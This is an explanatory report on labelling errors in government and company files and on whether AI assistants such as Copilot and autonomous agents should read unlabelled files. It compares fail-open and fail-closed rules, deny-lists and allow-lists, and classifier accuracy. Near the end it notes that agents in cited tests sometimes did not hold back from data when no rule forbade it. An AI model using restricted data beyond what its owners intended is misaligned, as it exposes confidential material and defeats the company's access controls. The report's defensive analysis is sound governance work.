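A labeled document can have the wrong label. In 2006 the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed 111 classified documents from five Pentagon offices for *Managing Sensitive Information*. It found at least one marking error in 92 of them (83%) and questioned the classification decision itself for 29 (26%).

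The second figure matters more to a company with an AI assistant. A marking error such as a missing declassification date doesn't change what a label rule does. Later reviews mostly counted errors of that kind. In a review under a 2010 law against over-classification, the Pentagon's inspector general found discrepancies in at least 70% of the documents examined, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*. The federation, which follows government secrecy, objected that the review tested whether officials followed procedure and largely ignored what they classified and why. The inspector general did find some over-classification, but the most common fault was incorrect marking.

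Other agencies had similar problems. Justice Department officials generally agreed with the department's Office of the Inspector General that some information in certain documents should not have been classified. CIGIE (2019), the council of US inspectors general, summarised reviews by 13 of its members. In 2013, all 13 reported faults in derivative classification, in which the writer of a new document carries over the classification of its sources or follows a written guide. In four of the five agencies where inspectors checked the guides, most lacked required elements, such as instructions for challenging a classification that seems wrong.

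None of these reviews reliably measures how often people choose the wrong level, because an inspector who disagrees with an official may also be mistaken. A better test would give the same documents to several people who couldn't see one another's answers. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), a study of State Department cables, called for such a test and suggested that it might be the government's first in 75 years, or at least the first with published results.

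Studies of how company employees choose labels are also hard to find, but Microsoft offers observations from its own staff in *Governance in the age of AI*. The company warns against a label such as "business-critical", because every employee's work feels critical to them, and says that employees keep the default label more often than not.

People have incentives to label files too high as well as too low, though it is unclear how strong these are. Someone who labels a file too low may take the blame for a leak, while a colleague who can't open an over-labelled file rarely traces the delay back to its author. Microsoft's justification prompt adds to the incentive to over-label, because it appears only when a user removes or lowers a label. Pentagon staff could choose "None" for limits on who may receive a CUI document, but the department's website counted a blank line as an error. When the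 DoD Office of Inspector General examined 40 types of document about one operation, only 12 had the first-page block. All 12 restricted who could receive the document, and eight used one of two options that exclude Congress. The inspectors attributed such choices partly to conflicting guidance.

A low label can be easier to use when a high one interferes with work. If the Highly Confidential label encrypts a file, an outside partner may be unable to open it. Microsoft warns that requiring labels without setting a default can frustrate users with frequent prompts, and frustrated users may pick any label that closes the prompt. At Microsoft, staff can lower the label on a file stored in a Highly Confidential site, but they can't raise a label above General in a General site. They have to move a file that needs a higher label elsewhere, which is more trouble than leaving its label unchanged.

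A rule that blocks Copilot from Highly Confidential files gives people another reason to choose a lower label. Someone on the finance team who wants Copilot to summarise a draft board paper can get the summary if they label the paper Confidential, but not if they label it Highly Confidential. The rule therefore makes the correct label less convenient for the people who handle the most sensitive files.

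### How well software chooses

Automatic labelling avoids those incentives, but tests can overstate its accuracy. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, trained six models to separate sensitive from non-sensitive US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. A simple model that weighs individual words was right 99% of the time when the cables still contained traces of their official classification, such as "(C)" or "(S)" at the start of a paragraph. After the team removed these traces, the same model's accuracy on a set of 16,000 cables fell to 86%.

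A company can use markings to find sensitive files, such as those with "Highly Confidential" in the header. But the planning spreadsheet with the board's margins has no header, so a model that learned to look for markings would miss it.

The most accurate model on the cleaned cables was BERT, a language model from 2018 that the team trained for the task. It found 86.7% of the sensitive cables, and 92.2% of those it flagged were sensitive. This precision depends on the mix of documents, because 52% of the cables in the test were sensitive. The published figures imply that BERT wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones. In a company with 10,000 files, of which 5% are restricted, the same error rates would give

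- restricted files found: 0.867 × 500 ≈ 433
- harmless files flagged: 0.081 × 9,500 ≈ 770
- precision: 433 / (433 + 770) ≈ 36%.

Nearly two-thirds of the flagged files would be harmless. Office files differ from cables, so the real rates could be better or worse. But false alarms will outnumber correct ones whenever restricted files are rare and the error rate is much higher than their share of all files. The test also merged every level of restriction into one class, so it doesn't show whether software can tell Confidential from Highly Confidential.

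Researchers have had few real government records to study. *SARA* (2024), a paper that introduces a new test collection, lists five earlier studies that all used the same 3,801 documents.

Language models can label text without special training, but their results depend heavily on the prompt. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, used 4,502 sentences from White House records of the Clinton years. The model had to pick out the 29% that revealed officials' advice or opinions before a decision, which US law lets agencies withhold. Qwen3.5 9B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, gave these results:

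| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A plain question | 46% | 71% |
| Two or three copies of the model voting | 40% | 77% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with examples the model had got wrong | 80% | 54% |
| BERT, trained on the task in earlier research | 71% | 73% |

The best prompt found far more of the sensitive sentences than the plain question, but nearly half of what it flagged was harmless. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-cost commercial model, reached 81% recall and 55% precision with the plain question. Stronger models may do better, but part of the difficulty is in the task itself, because even a lawyer sometimes has to use judgement to decide whether a sentence is advice or fact.

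Scores are higher when the software only has to recognise a type of content. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to sort documents into seven categories, such as medical, financial and safe. It correctly classified 95.0% of 1,000 invented documents, while commercial models given only a prompt scored between 75% and 80%. On 500 documents from public collections, it scored 93.8%.

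Those public documents covered only four of the categories. They included none from Confidential, the category closest to board papers, so the evidence for that category comes from 100 invented documents. One of the paper's examples of a Confidential document has Top Secret markings, which raises the same doubt as the traces in the cables. A document's type also doesn't determine its sensitivity level. Quarterly results are financial both before and after the company publishes them, but they are restricted only before.

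Thornton and colleagues tested sensitivity levels in an experiment with invented clinic documents. Their models chose the right class for nearly every employment record and public document. They did worse on ordinary clinical records (59% to 79% correct) and financial ones (48% to 88%), and most mistakes were in documents that contained both clinical and financial material. Office documents often mix material too. For example, a project update may have two pages of harmless news and one line about profit margins.

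### A trial on real government records

The US State Department has used automatic classification on real classified records, with encouraging results. By law, it must review classified cables for release after 25 years, and there are now too many for its human reviewers to handle. The team began with cables because they have a uniform structure and reviewers had already made decisions on many of them, according to State Department (2024) slides.

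The department trained a model on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then ran it on more than 78,000 from 1997. The model sorted them into those to release, those to withhold and those a person should read. Government Executive (2023) reports that its decisions matched human reviewers' about 96% of the time and that it cut their workload by up to 63%. The department then used the model for the 1998 cables. People still read the uncertain ones and a random sample of the rest.

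In these quality checks, reviewers agreed with 99.9% of the model's 1,587 decisions to release a cable, so it had wrongly cleared only one or two, according to slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Reviewers agreed less often with its decisions to withhold: 86.9% in one check of 1,427 cables and 58.1% in another of 405. Agreement rates also depend on how well reviewers understand the guidance. The slides attribute the 58.1% figure to reviewers who had misread it, and report that the problem disappeared after the department explained the policy again.

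Sending doubtful cases to a person is a large part of why so few secrets slipped through. A company could copy this design, but it would be at a disadvantage because it has many kinds of files and probably no archive of careful decisions to train on. Manual review may also cost too much. About 20% of the 1998 cables needed a human reader. At that rate, a company that creates 10,000 files a week would need someone to read 2,000 of them.

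### Content with no usable label

Coverage figures usually count files, but an assistant also reads chats, web pages and data from other systems. As of April 2026, Microsoft lists several kinds of content for which Copilot has no label to use, even in a company that labels every file. Text that people copy by hand has the same problem:

| Content | Why there is no usable label | What it could reveal at the analyst's company |
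|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled files in a labelled site or team | The site's label doesn't pass to the items in it | A draft budget in a Highly Confidential finance site |
| Channel messages, site pages and lists | These don't take on the label of their team or site either | A list of planned redundancies |
| Chats from protected Teams meetings | Copilot doesn't recognise the labels on meetings and chats | Directors' comments on the quarter |
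| The time and guest list of a meeting | The label covers only the body of the invitation | A meeting with a rival's lawyers |
| Data from connected outside systems | Copilot Chat doesn't recognise labels from these sources | Sales figures from Power BI, Microsoft's reporting tool |
| Files from another organisation | Copilot can read only the company's own labels | The auditor's draft accounts |
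| Pasted excerpts and retyped figures | The label stays with the original file | The margins in the planning spreadsheet |

The auditor correctly labelled the accounts Highly Confidential, and that label is still in the file when it reaches the finance director. But the label belongs to the auditor's organisation, so the company's Copilot can't use it, and someone at the company has to label the file again.

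A complete copy of a file normally keeps its label, but an excerpt does not. People often make excerpts because they want the important part, so the few lines someone pastes from a 60-page board paper may be more sensitive than most of the other pages.

### The dispute over default labels

The quickest way to raise coverage is to label everything by default and have people correct the exceptions. Microsoft recommends this in its "secure by default" guide because, it argues, labelling by hand or only with automatic classifiers spreads too slowly. The administrator gives each SharePoint site a label and sets its document library to apply a matching one to new files, so a file created in a Confidential site starts out Confidential.

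Microsoft employees must label every site they create, and the company deletes sites without a label. Files in OneDrive, where staff keep their own work, start with a Confidential label, which prevents outsiders from decrypting them. *How Microsoft Does IT* (Johnson, 2026), a set of slides by an architect in Microsoft's IT organisation, describes the site's default label as the "99% case", with DLP to catch the other 1%. The slides present this as a rule of thumb and give no measurements to support it.

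Default labels work well where a site holds one kind of material. If the board's library labels every new file Highly Confidential, the company secretary doesn't have to remember to label it, and nobody has to train a classifier. The label also protects a file after someone moves or downloads it, while the site's own settings may not.

The objection is that a default label records where a file was created and carries little information about its contents. The planning spreadsheet sits on an ordinary team site, so a default would mark it General, and it would then look as if someone had judged it harmless. In the example of the company with 1,000 files, labelling the 300 unlabelled files Internal by default would raise coverage from 70% to 100%, but recall would stay at 60%. The 25 restricted files that had no label would now have one that is too low, and a coverage report would no longer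 show that anything was missing.

Default labels can also be too high. If a finance site's default is Highly Confidential, its holiday rota gets that label too until somebody changes it. A label rule would keep Copilot from using the rota, and staff who see the highest label on trivial files may stop taking it seriously.

Microsoft gives mixed advice on how strict a default label should be. Its general guide to labels warns that encryption is usually a bad default for documents because outside partners may be unable to open them. Yet its secure-by-default guide is built around encryption, and Johnson describes a move towards defaults "with protection". A company that rarely shares files with outsiders can encrypt by default more easily than one that works with clients every day.

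The argument was still going on in November 2026. In *You labelled your data. Now prove it means something* (Agder in the cloud, 2026), Åsne Holtklimpen described the disagreement that followed an earlier article's mention of default labels. Holtklimpen argued that organisations spend far more time setting up protection than proving that it works, and suggested trying to use a document labelled Confidential, for instance by sharing it outside the company.

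That test shows what a label does, but a company has to read a sample of files to check whether they have the right labels. It could draw 300 files at random from those marked Internal and have two people judge each one separately. Finding none that belongs in a higher class would rule out an error rate above about 1%, as with 300 clean answers from Copilot. A company with 100,000 Internal files could still have almost 1,000 that should be restricted, so it makes sense to take extra samples from the sites where the finance team and the directors' assistants work.

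## What should happen to items with no label or the wrong one?

Some files will have no label, however carefully a company checks. A *fail-open* rule lets the assistant read these files, while a *fail-closed* rule blocks them. When the analyst asks about last quarter, a fail-open rule lets the assistant draw on the unlabelled planning spreadsheet that holds the board's margins. A fail-closed rule prevents this, but it also blocks any unlabelled sales summary that a colleague wrote for analysts like her.

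Take a company with 100,000 files, of which 60,000 carry some label. It has 5,000 restricted files, and 4,000 of those have the restricted label. Assume for now that the other 1,000 have no label at all. Either rule withholds the 4,000, so the choice affects only the 40,000 unlabelled files:

- **Fail-open** leaves all 40,000 readable, including the 1,000 restricted ones.
- **Fail-closed** withholds all 40,000, of which 39,000 are harmless.

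The company therefore withholds 39 harmless files for each restricted file it protects. Failing closed is worthwhile only if leaving one restricted file readable does more harm, on average, than withholding 39 harmless ones. A bank preparing a merger may well think it does, but a furniture retailer probably won't.

### The case for each default

An assistant that can't see two-fifths of a company's files gives incomplete answers. If this keeps happening, staff may stop using it or paste their files into a public chatbot that the company doesn't control. Failing open avoids this. Permissions still apply, so the assistant shows the 1,000 exposed files only to people who could already open them. If the company has good permissions, that may be enough protection for most of its files.

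Failing closed protects even the files nobody has thought about. The mistakes it causes are also easier to notice. A director whose sales forecast is missing from an answer will complain, but an analyst who receives the margins may not realise anything went wrong.

It is less clear which default helps adoption. IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* cites a Gartner survey of IT leaders in which oversharing led 40% of organisations to delay Copilot by three months or more. Some of them might have started sooner with a strict default, even if the assistant had less to read, but this is a guess because the survey didn't cover defaults.

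Failing closed also gives people a reason to label their files, since the assistant can't read a file without a label. But the quickest way to release a file is to pick any label the rule allows. If the finance colleague marks the planning spreadsheet Internal to get a summary, the file goes from having no label to having the wrong one, and a fail-closed rule lets the assistant read it from then on.

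### How a few missing labels add up

In the example, one restricted file in five lacks its label. That may sound tolerable, but a question often bears on several files. If five restricted files are relevant and each has a 20% chance of lacking its label, the chance that a fail-open rule leaves at least one readable is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, or 67%.

The figure is the chance that a restricted file is available to the search. For its contents to reach the answer, the user must also have permission to open the file, and the search must rank it highly enough.

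The calculation assumes that people forget labels independently for each file. In practice the omissions probably cluster, because one person or team tends to label everything or nothing. If all five files come from a single team that labels all of its files or none, the chance of exposure falls to 20%, but any exposure includes all five files. If two files come from one such team and three from another, the chance is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The average number of readable files is one in every case.

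Clustering therefore means that fewer questions lead to exposure, but the exposure is worse where it happens. It also makes a company-wide average misleading. If the finance team is the one that doesn't label its files, every question about the quarter involves unlabelled files, while a tester who asks about other departments finds nothing wrong.

### A test with missing labels

Liu and colleagues tested both defaults in October 2026 as part of their experiments with protected documents. They removed or changed labels, then measured how many forbidden documents passed the filter and how often the models copied at least 20 consecutive tokens from them. They also scored the answers to ordinary questions. Each range covers four small models:

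| State of the labels | Forbidden documents that passed the filter | Copying from forbidden documents | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 0% | 0% | 0.250 to 0.369 |
| Some missing, fail-open | 12.5% | 9.4% to 12.5% | 0.252 to 0.369 |
| Some missing, fail-closed | 0% | 0% | 0.226 to 0.349 |
| Some wrong | 12.5% | 0% to 12.5% | 0.241 to 0.350 |

With 12.5% of labels missing, the fail-open rule admitted one forbidden document in eight. The models copied from most or all of these, so later steps did little to make up for the missing labels. The fail-closed rule stopped the copying completely.

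Failing closed lowered scores only modestly, by about 0.02 at each end of their range. The score measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer, so long answers score lower even when they are right. In a separate check on one model, the score rose from 18.9 to 46.8 out of 100 when the instructions asked for short answers, although those answers contained the correct information less often. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the scores.

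A fail-closed rule would probably do more harm in an office than Liu and colleagues found. In the example company, 39,000 of the 95,000 harmless files have no label, so if a question depends on a single harmless file, there is about a 41% chance that the rule will block that file. Liu and colleagues removed far fewer labels, and they don't say how they chose which documents to remove them from. If those documents had all been on one subject, answers to questions about that subject would have been much worse than the average suggests.

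The last row shows a problem with both defaults. A forbidden document with a wrong label passed the filter as easily as an unlabelled one did under the fail-open rule. In the example, if 400 of the 1,000 missed files had a label that was too low instead of none, failing closed would protect only the other 600. Software that inspects the text of labelled files as well as unlabelled ones can help. A second, independent condition can also help, as the tenant check did when Thornton corrupted sensitivity labels at random.

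### Deny-lists and allow-lists

An administrator can write a label rule in two ways. A deny-list names the labels that the assistant may not read, and an allow-list names the only labels that it may. If λ(x) is the label of item x, D the deny-list and A the allow-list, the rules are:

- Deny-list: withhold x if λ(x) ∈ D.
- Allow-list: admit x only if λ(x) ∈ A.

If every file had one of the company's labels and the two lists covered all of them between them, the rules would give the same results. They part ways when λ(x) doesn't exist or isn't on either list. An unlabelled file can't match an entry in D, so the deny-list has no reason to withhold it. It can't match an entry in A either, so the allow-list has no reason to admit it. Suppose the analyst's company puts only Highly Confidential on its deny-list, or Public, Internal and Confidential on its allow-list:

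| Item | Deny-list | Allow-list |
|---|---|---|
| Board paper labelled Highly Confidential | Withholds it | Withholds it |
| Department budget labelled Confidential | Admits it | Admits it |
| Planning spreadsheet with no label | Admits it | Withholds it |
| Draft accounts with only the auditor's own label | Admits it | Withholds it |
| File with a label that the company created last week | Admits it | Withholds it |
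| Board paper mislabelled Internal | Admits it | Admits it |

Microsoft's rule for Copilot is a deny-list. As of April 2026, Microsoft's listed conditions for the rule include no allow-list and no test for unlabeled items.

An administrator can't solve this by putting every label on the deny-list. Copilot would lose access to all labelled files, including the public ones, but keep access to the 40,000 unlabelled files.

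A company can approximate an allow-list by giving unlabelled files a default label, such as "Not yet reviewed", and adding it to the deny-list, which gives the rule a label to match. The new label should have the lowest priority, so that replacing it with any other counts as raising the label and doesn't prompt the user for a justification. If the default applies only to new files, the assistant can still read the old ones. Hoitingh, a practitioner who follows Microsoft's data protection tools, wrote in December 2026 that applying default library labels to files already in storage is a practical way to cover older repositories.

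Companies that build their own assistant can write either kind of list, but may get the wrong default by accident. In SQL, the usual language for database queries, the condition "label is not equal to Highly Confidential" is neither true nor false for a row with no label, so the database leaves that row out and the filter fails closed. Many search engines, given a similar exclusion, return documents that have no label field. Tests that use planted documents should therefore include one with no label.

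A label can also seem to be missing because of a software fault. Until Microsoft changed how Office looks up labels in 2026, Copilot's rule couldn't detect the label on a board paper saved to a laptop. A fail-open system treats a file as unlabelled when the lookup fails, and lets the assistant read it. A company can fail open for unlabelled files and still fail closed for failed lookups, if its software can distinguish the two cases.

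### Microsoft's plan for unlabelled files

Microsoft intends to close part of the gap in Cowork, its assistant for long tasks. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reported on 3 December that a planned DLP control would keep "pre-classified" sensitive files and emails out of Cowork's answers even when they have no label. It gave January 2027 as the estimated date for both the preview and general availability. That schedule is tight, and Microsoft finished extending the label rule to local files about two months later than first planned.

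Hoitingh describes a similar change among the announcements at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference. Protecting items based on their content and scanning attachments would make companies less dependent on labelling everything. Most of the announced features enter public preview in January 2027, and until then files uploaded or linked in Copilot prompts remain unscanned.

"Pre-classified" suggests that software would examine each file in advance and record whether it contains, for example, bank account numbers. When someone asks a question, the control would check that record rather than reread the file. The record is in effect a second label, written by a machine, and it can also be missing or out of date. A file might pass because the scanner hasn't reached it, can't read its format, or examined it before someone added the sensitive part. The planning spreadsheet might pass even after a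 scan, because its margins match no standard pattern.

A company would also have to maintain the classification, which Hoitingh advises treating as an ongoing service with a quality target. Microsoft is improving its built-in detectors, which will change what existing rules match, so Hoitingh recommends planning tests for unexpected blocks and gaps. Depending on how Microsoft builds the control, it might also catch files whose label is too low, which a rule that blocks unlabeled files can't do.

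### Policies between the two defaults

A company doesn't have to treat all 40,000 unlabelled files alike. It can look for groups in which restricted files are more common, so that it gives up fewer harmless ones for each restricted file it protects. The last two rows of this table rest on invented but plausible figures:

| Policy for unlabelled files | Restricted files still readable | Harmless files withheld | Harmless files withheld per restricted file protected |
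|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | 1,000 | 0 | None |
| Fail-closed | 0 | 39,000 | 39 |
| Withhold those on sensitive sites | 400 | 3,400 | 5.7 |
| Withhold those that a classifier flags | 133 | 3,159 | 3.6 |

The site row is based on the assumption that the finance, legal and personnel sites hold 4,000 of the unlabelled files, including 600 of the restricted ones. The classifier row uses the error rates of the BERT model that researchers tried on US diplomatic cables. Office files could give quite different results, but either policy could do much better than a blanket default if the company can accept that some restricted files will remain readable.

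**Exclusion by location** works today. Restricted Content Discovery hides a SharePoint site from Copilot's search whatever labels its files have, so it also hides harmless files that are correctly labelled. Sensitive material is found in predictable places such as payroll folders, but the auditors of the US tax agency also found it on sites where it didn't belong. This policy would miss the planning spreadsheet, which is on an ordinary team site.

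Microsoft has a rule that stops Copilot from processing emails sent from outside the company. It is off by default, and a 2026 notice, Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, gave June to August as its rollout period. Because the rule depends on an email's origin and doesn't need a label, it would also keep Copilot from using an unlabelled email sent by the company's auditor. A sales team that relies on customers' emails could hardly use the rule.

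**Quarantine until labelled** withholds a file until someone classifies it. SharePoint has a similar setting, "sensitive by default", which keeps guests from opening a new file until DLP software has scanned it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Purview DLP Blocks Sharing Files with Specific Domains or Users* notes that administrators can combine this setting with sensitivity labels. However, the setting restricts only guests, so it doesn't keep an employee's assistant from reading the file.

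For an assistant, quarantine suits new files better than old ones. The person who wrote a new file is available and knows what is in it, while many of the people who wrote the 40,000 old files have left. At 500 files a week, clearing that backlog would take 80 weeks. The company could instead label old files when someone needs them. According to Redmond, Copilot's message about withheld content can include a custom link, which could lead to instructions for getting a file reviewed. The reviewer should not be the person waiting for the summary, who has an incentive to choose a low label.

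There seems to be no published trial of quarantine for office assistants. The nearest evidence is Liu and colleagues' fail-closed result, which shows that withholding unlabelled documents works, but not how quickly or carefully people would label them.

### Stricter defaults for agents

A company might fail open when an employee chats with the assistant and fail closed when an agent works alone. In a chat, the analyst reads the answer before anything else happens, and may notice that the margins shouldn't be there. An agent may put the margins into a presentation and send it before anyone checks it.

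Microsoft documents Cowork's security features separately from ordinary Copilot's because Cowork can behave differently during long tasks across several programs. As of June 2026, Cowork could carry out tasks in a browser and save the files it made to the user's OneDrive. It could also run prompts on a schedule, so it could read an unlabelled file with nobody at the keyboard.

Such arrangements are common in large companies. *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* (Help Net Security, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy EY of senior AI executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Among those whose organisations used AI agents, 85% said that some of their systems acted without a person involved at the time. The article also quotes Bruno Kurtic, head of the security company Bedrock Data, who says that the riskiest agent activity in its early deployments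 often matched no existing policy. Kurtic sells a product for this problem, but he describes a real weakness of deny-lists, which stop only what someone thought to list.

Agents also read more. If a long task involves 20 restricted files instead of five, and each again has an independent 20% chance of lacking its label, the chance that at least one is readable rises from 67% to about 99%. The company also can't count on the agent to hold back when it finds no rule, as Zhao and Lin's tests with missing records showed for some privacy tasks.

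This evidence supports a stricter default for agents only indirectly, since none of these sources compared the two defaults on the same work. A stricter default could also cause more problems for agents than in chat. An agent asked to assemble a quarterly report may need dozens of files, and if a few are withheld, the report may be incomplete in ways that its reader can't see.

Different defaults also require separate rules. A Microsoft roadmap entry from September 2026 presents a single DLP policy for Copilot and Cowork as a convenience for administrators. A company that wants stricter rules for Cowork should check whether it can still set them separately.

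Information-flow control offers a less drastic option. The software could let the agent read an unlabelled file but treat its text as Highly Confidential until someone reviews it. The agent could then finish the quarterly report and save it where only the director can open it, but couldn't email it to the analyst. However, with 39,000 harmless files treated as Highly Confidential, a person would have to approve much of what the agent wrote before it could be shared.
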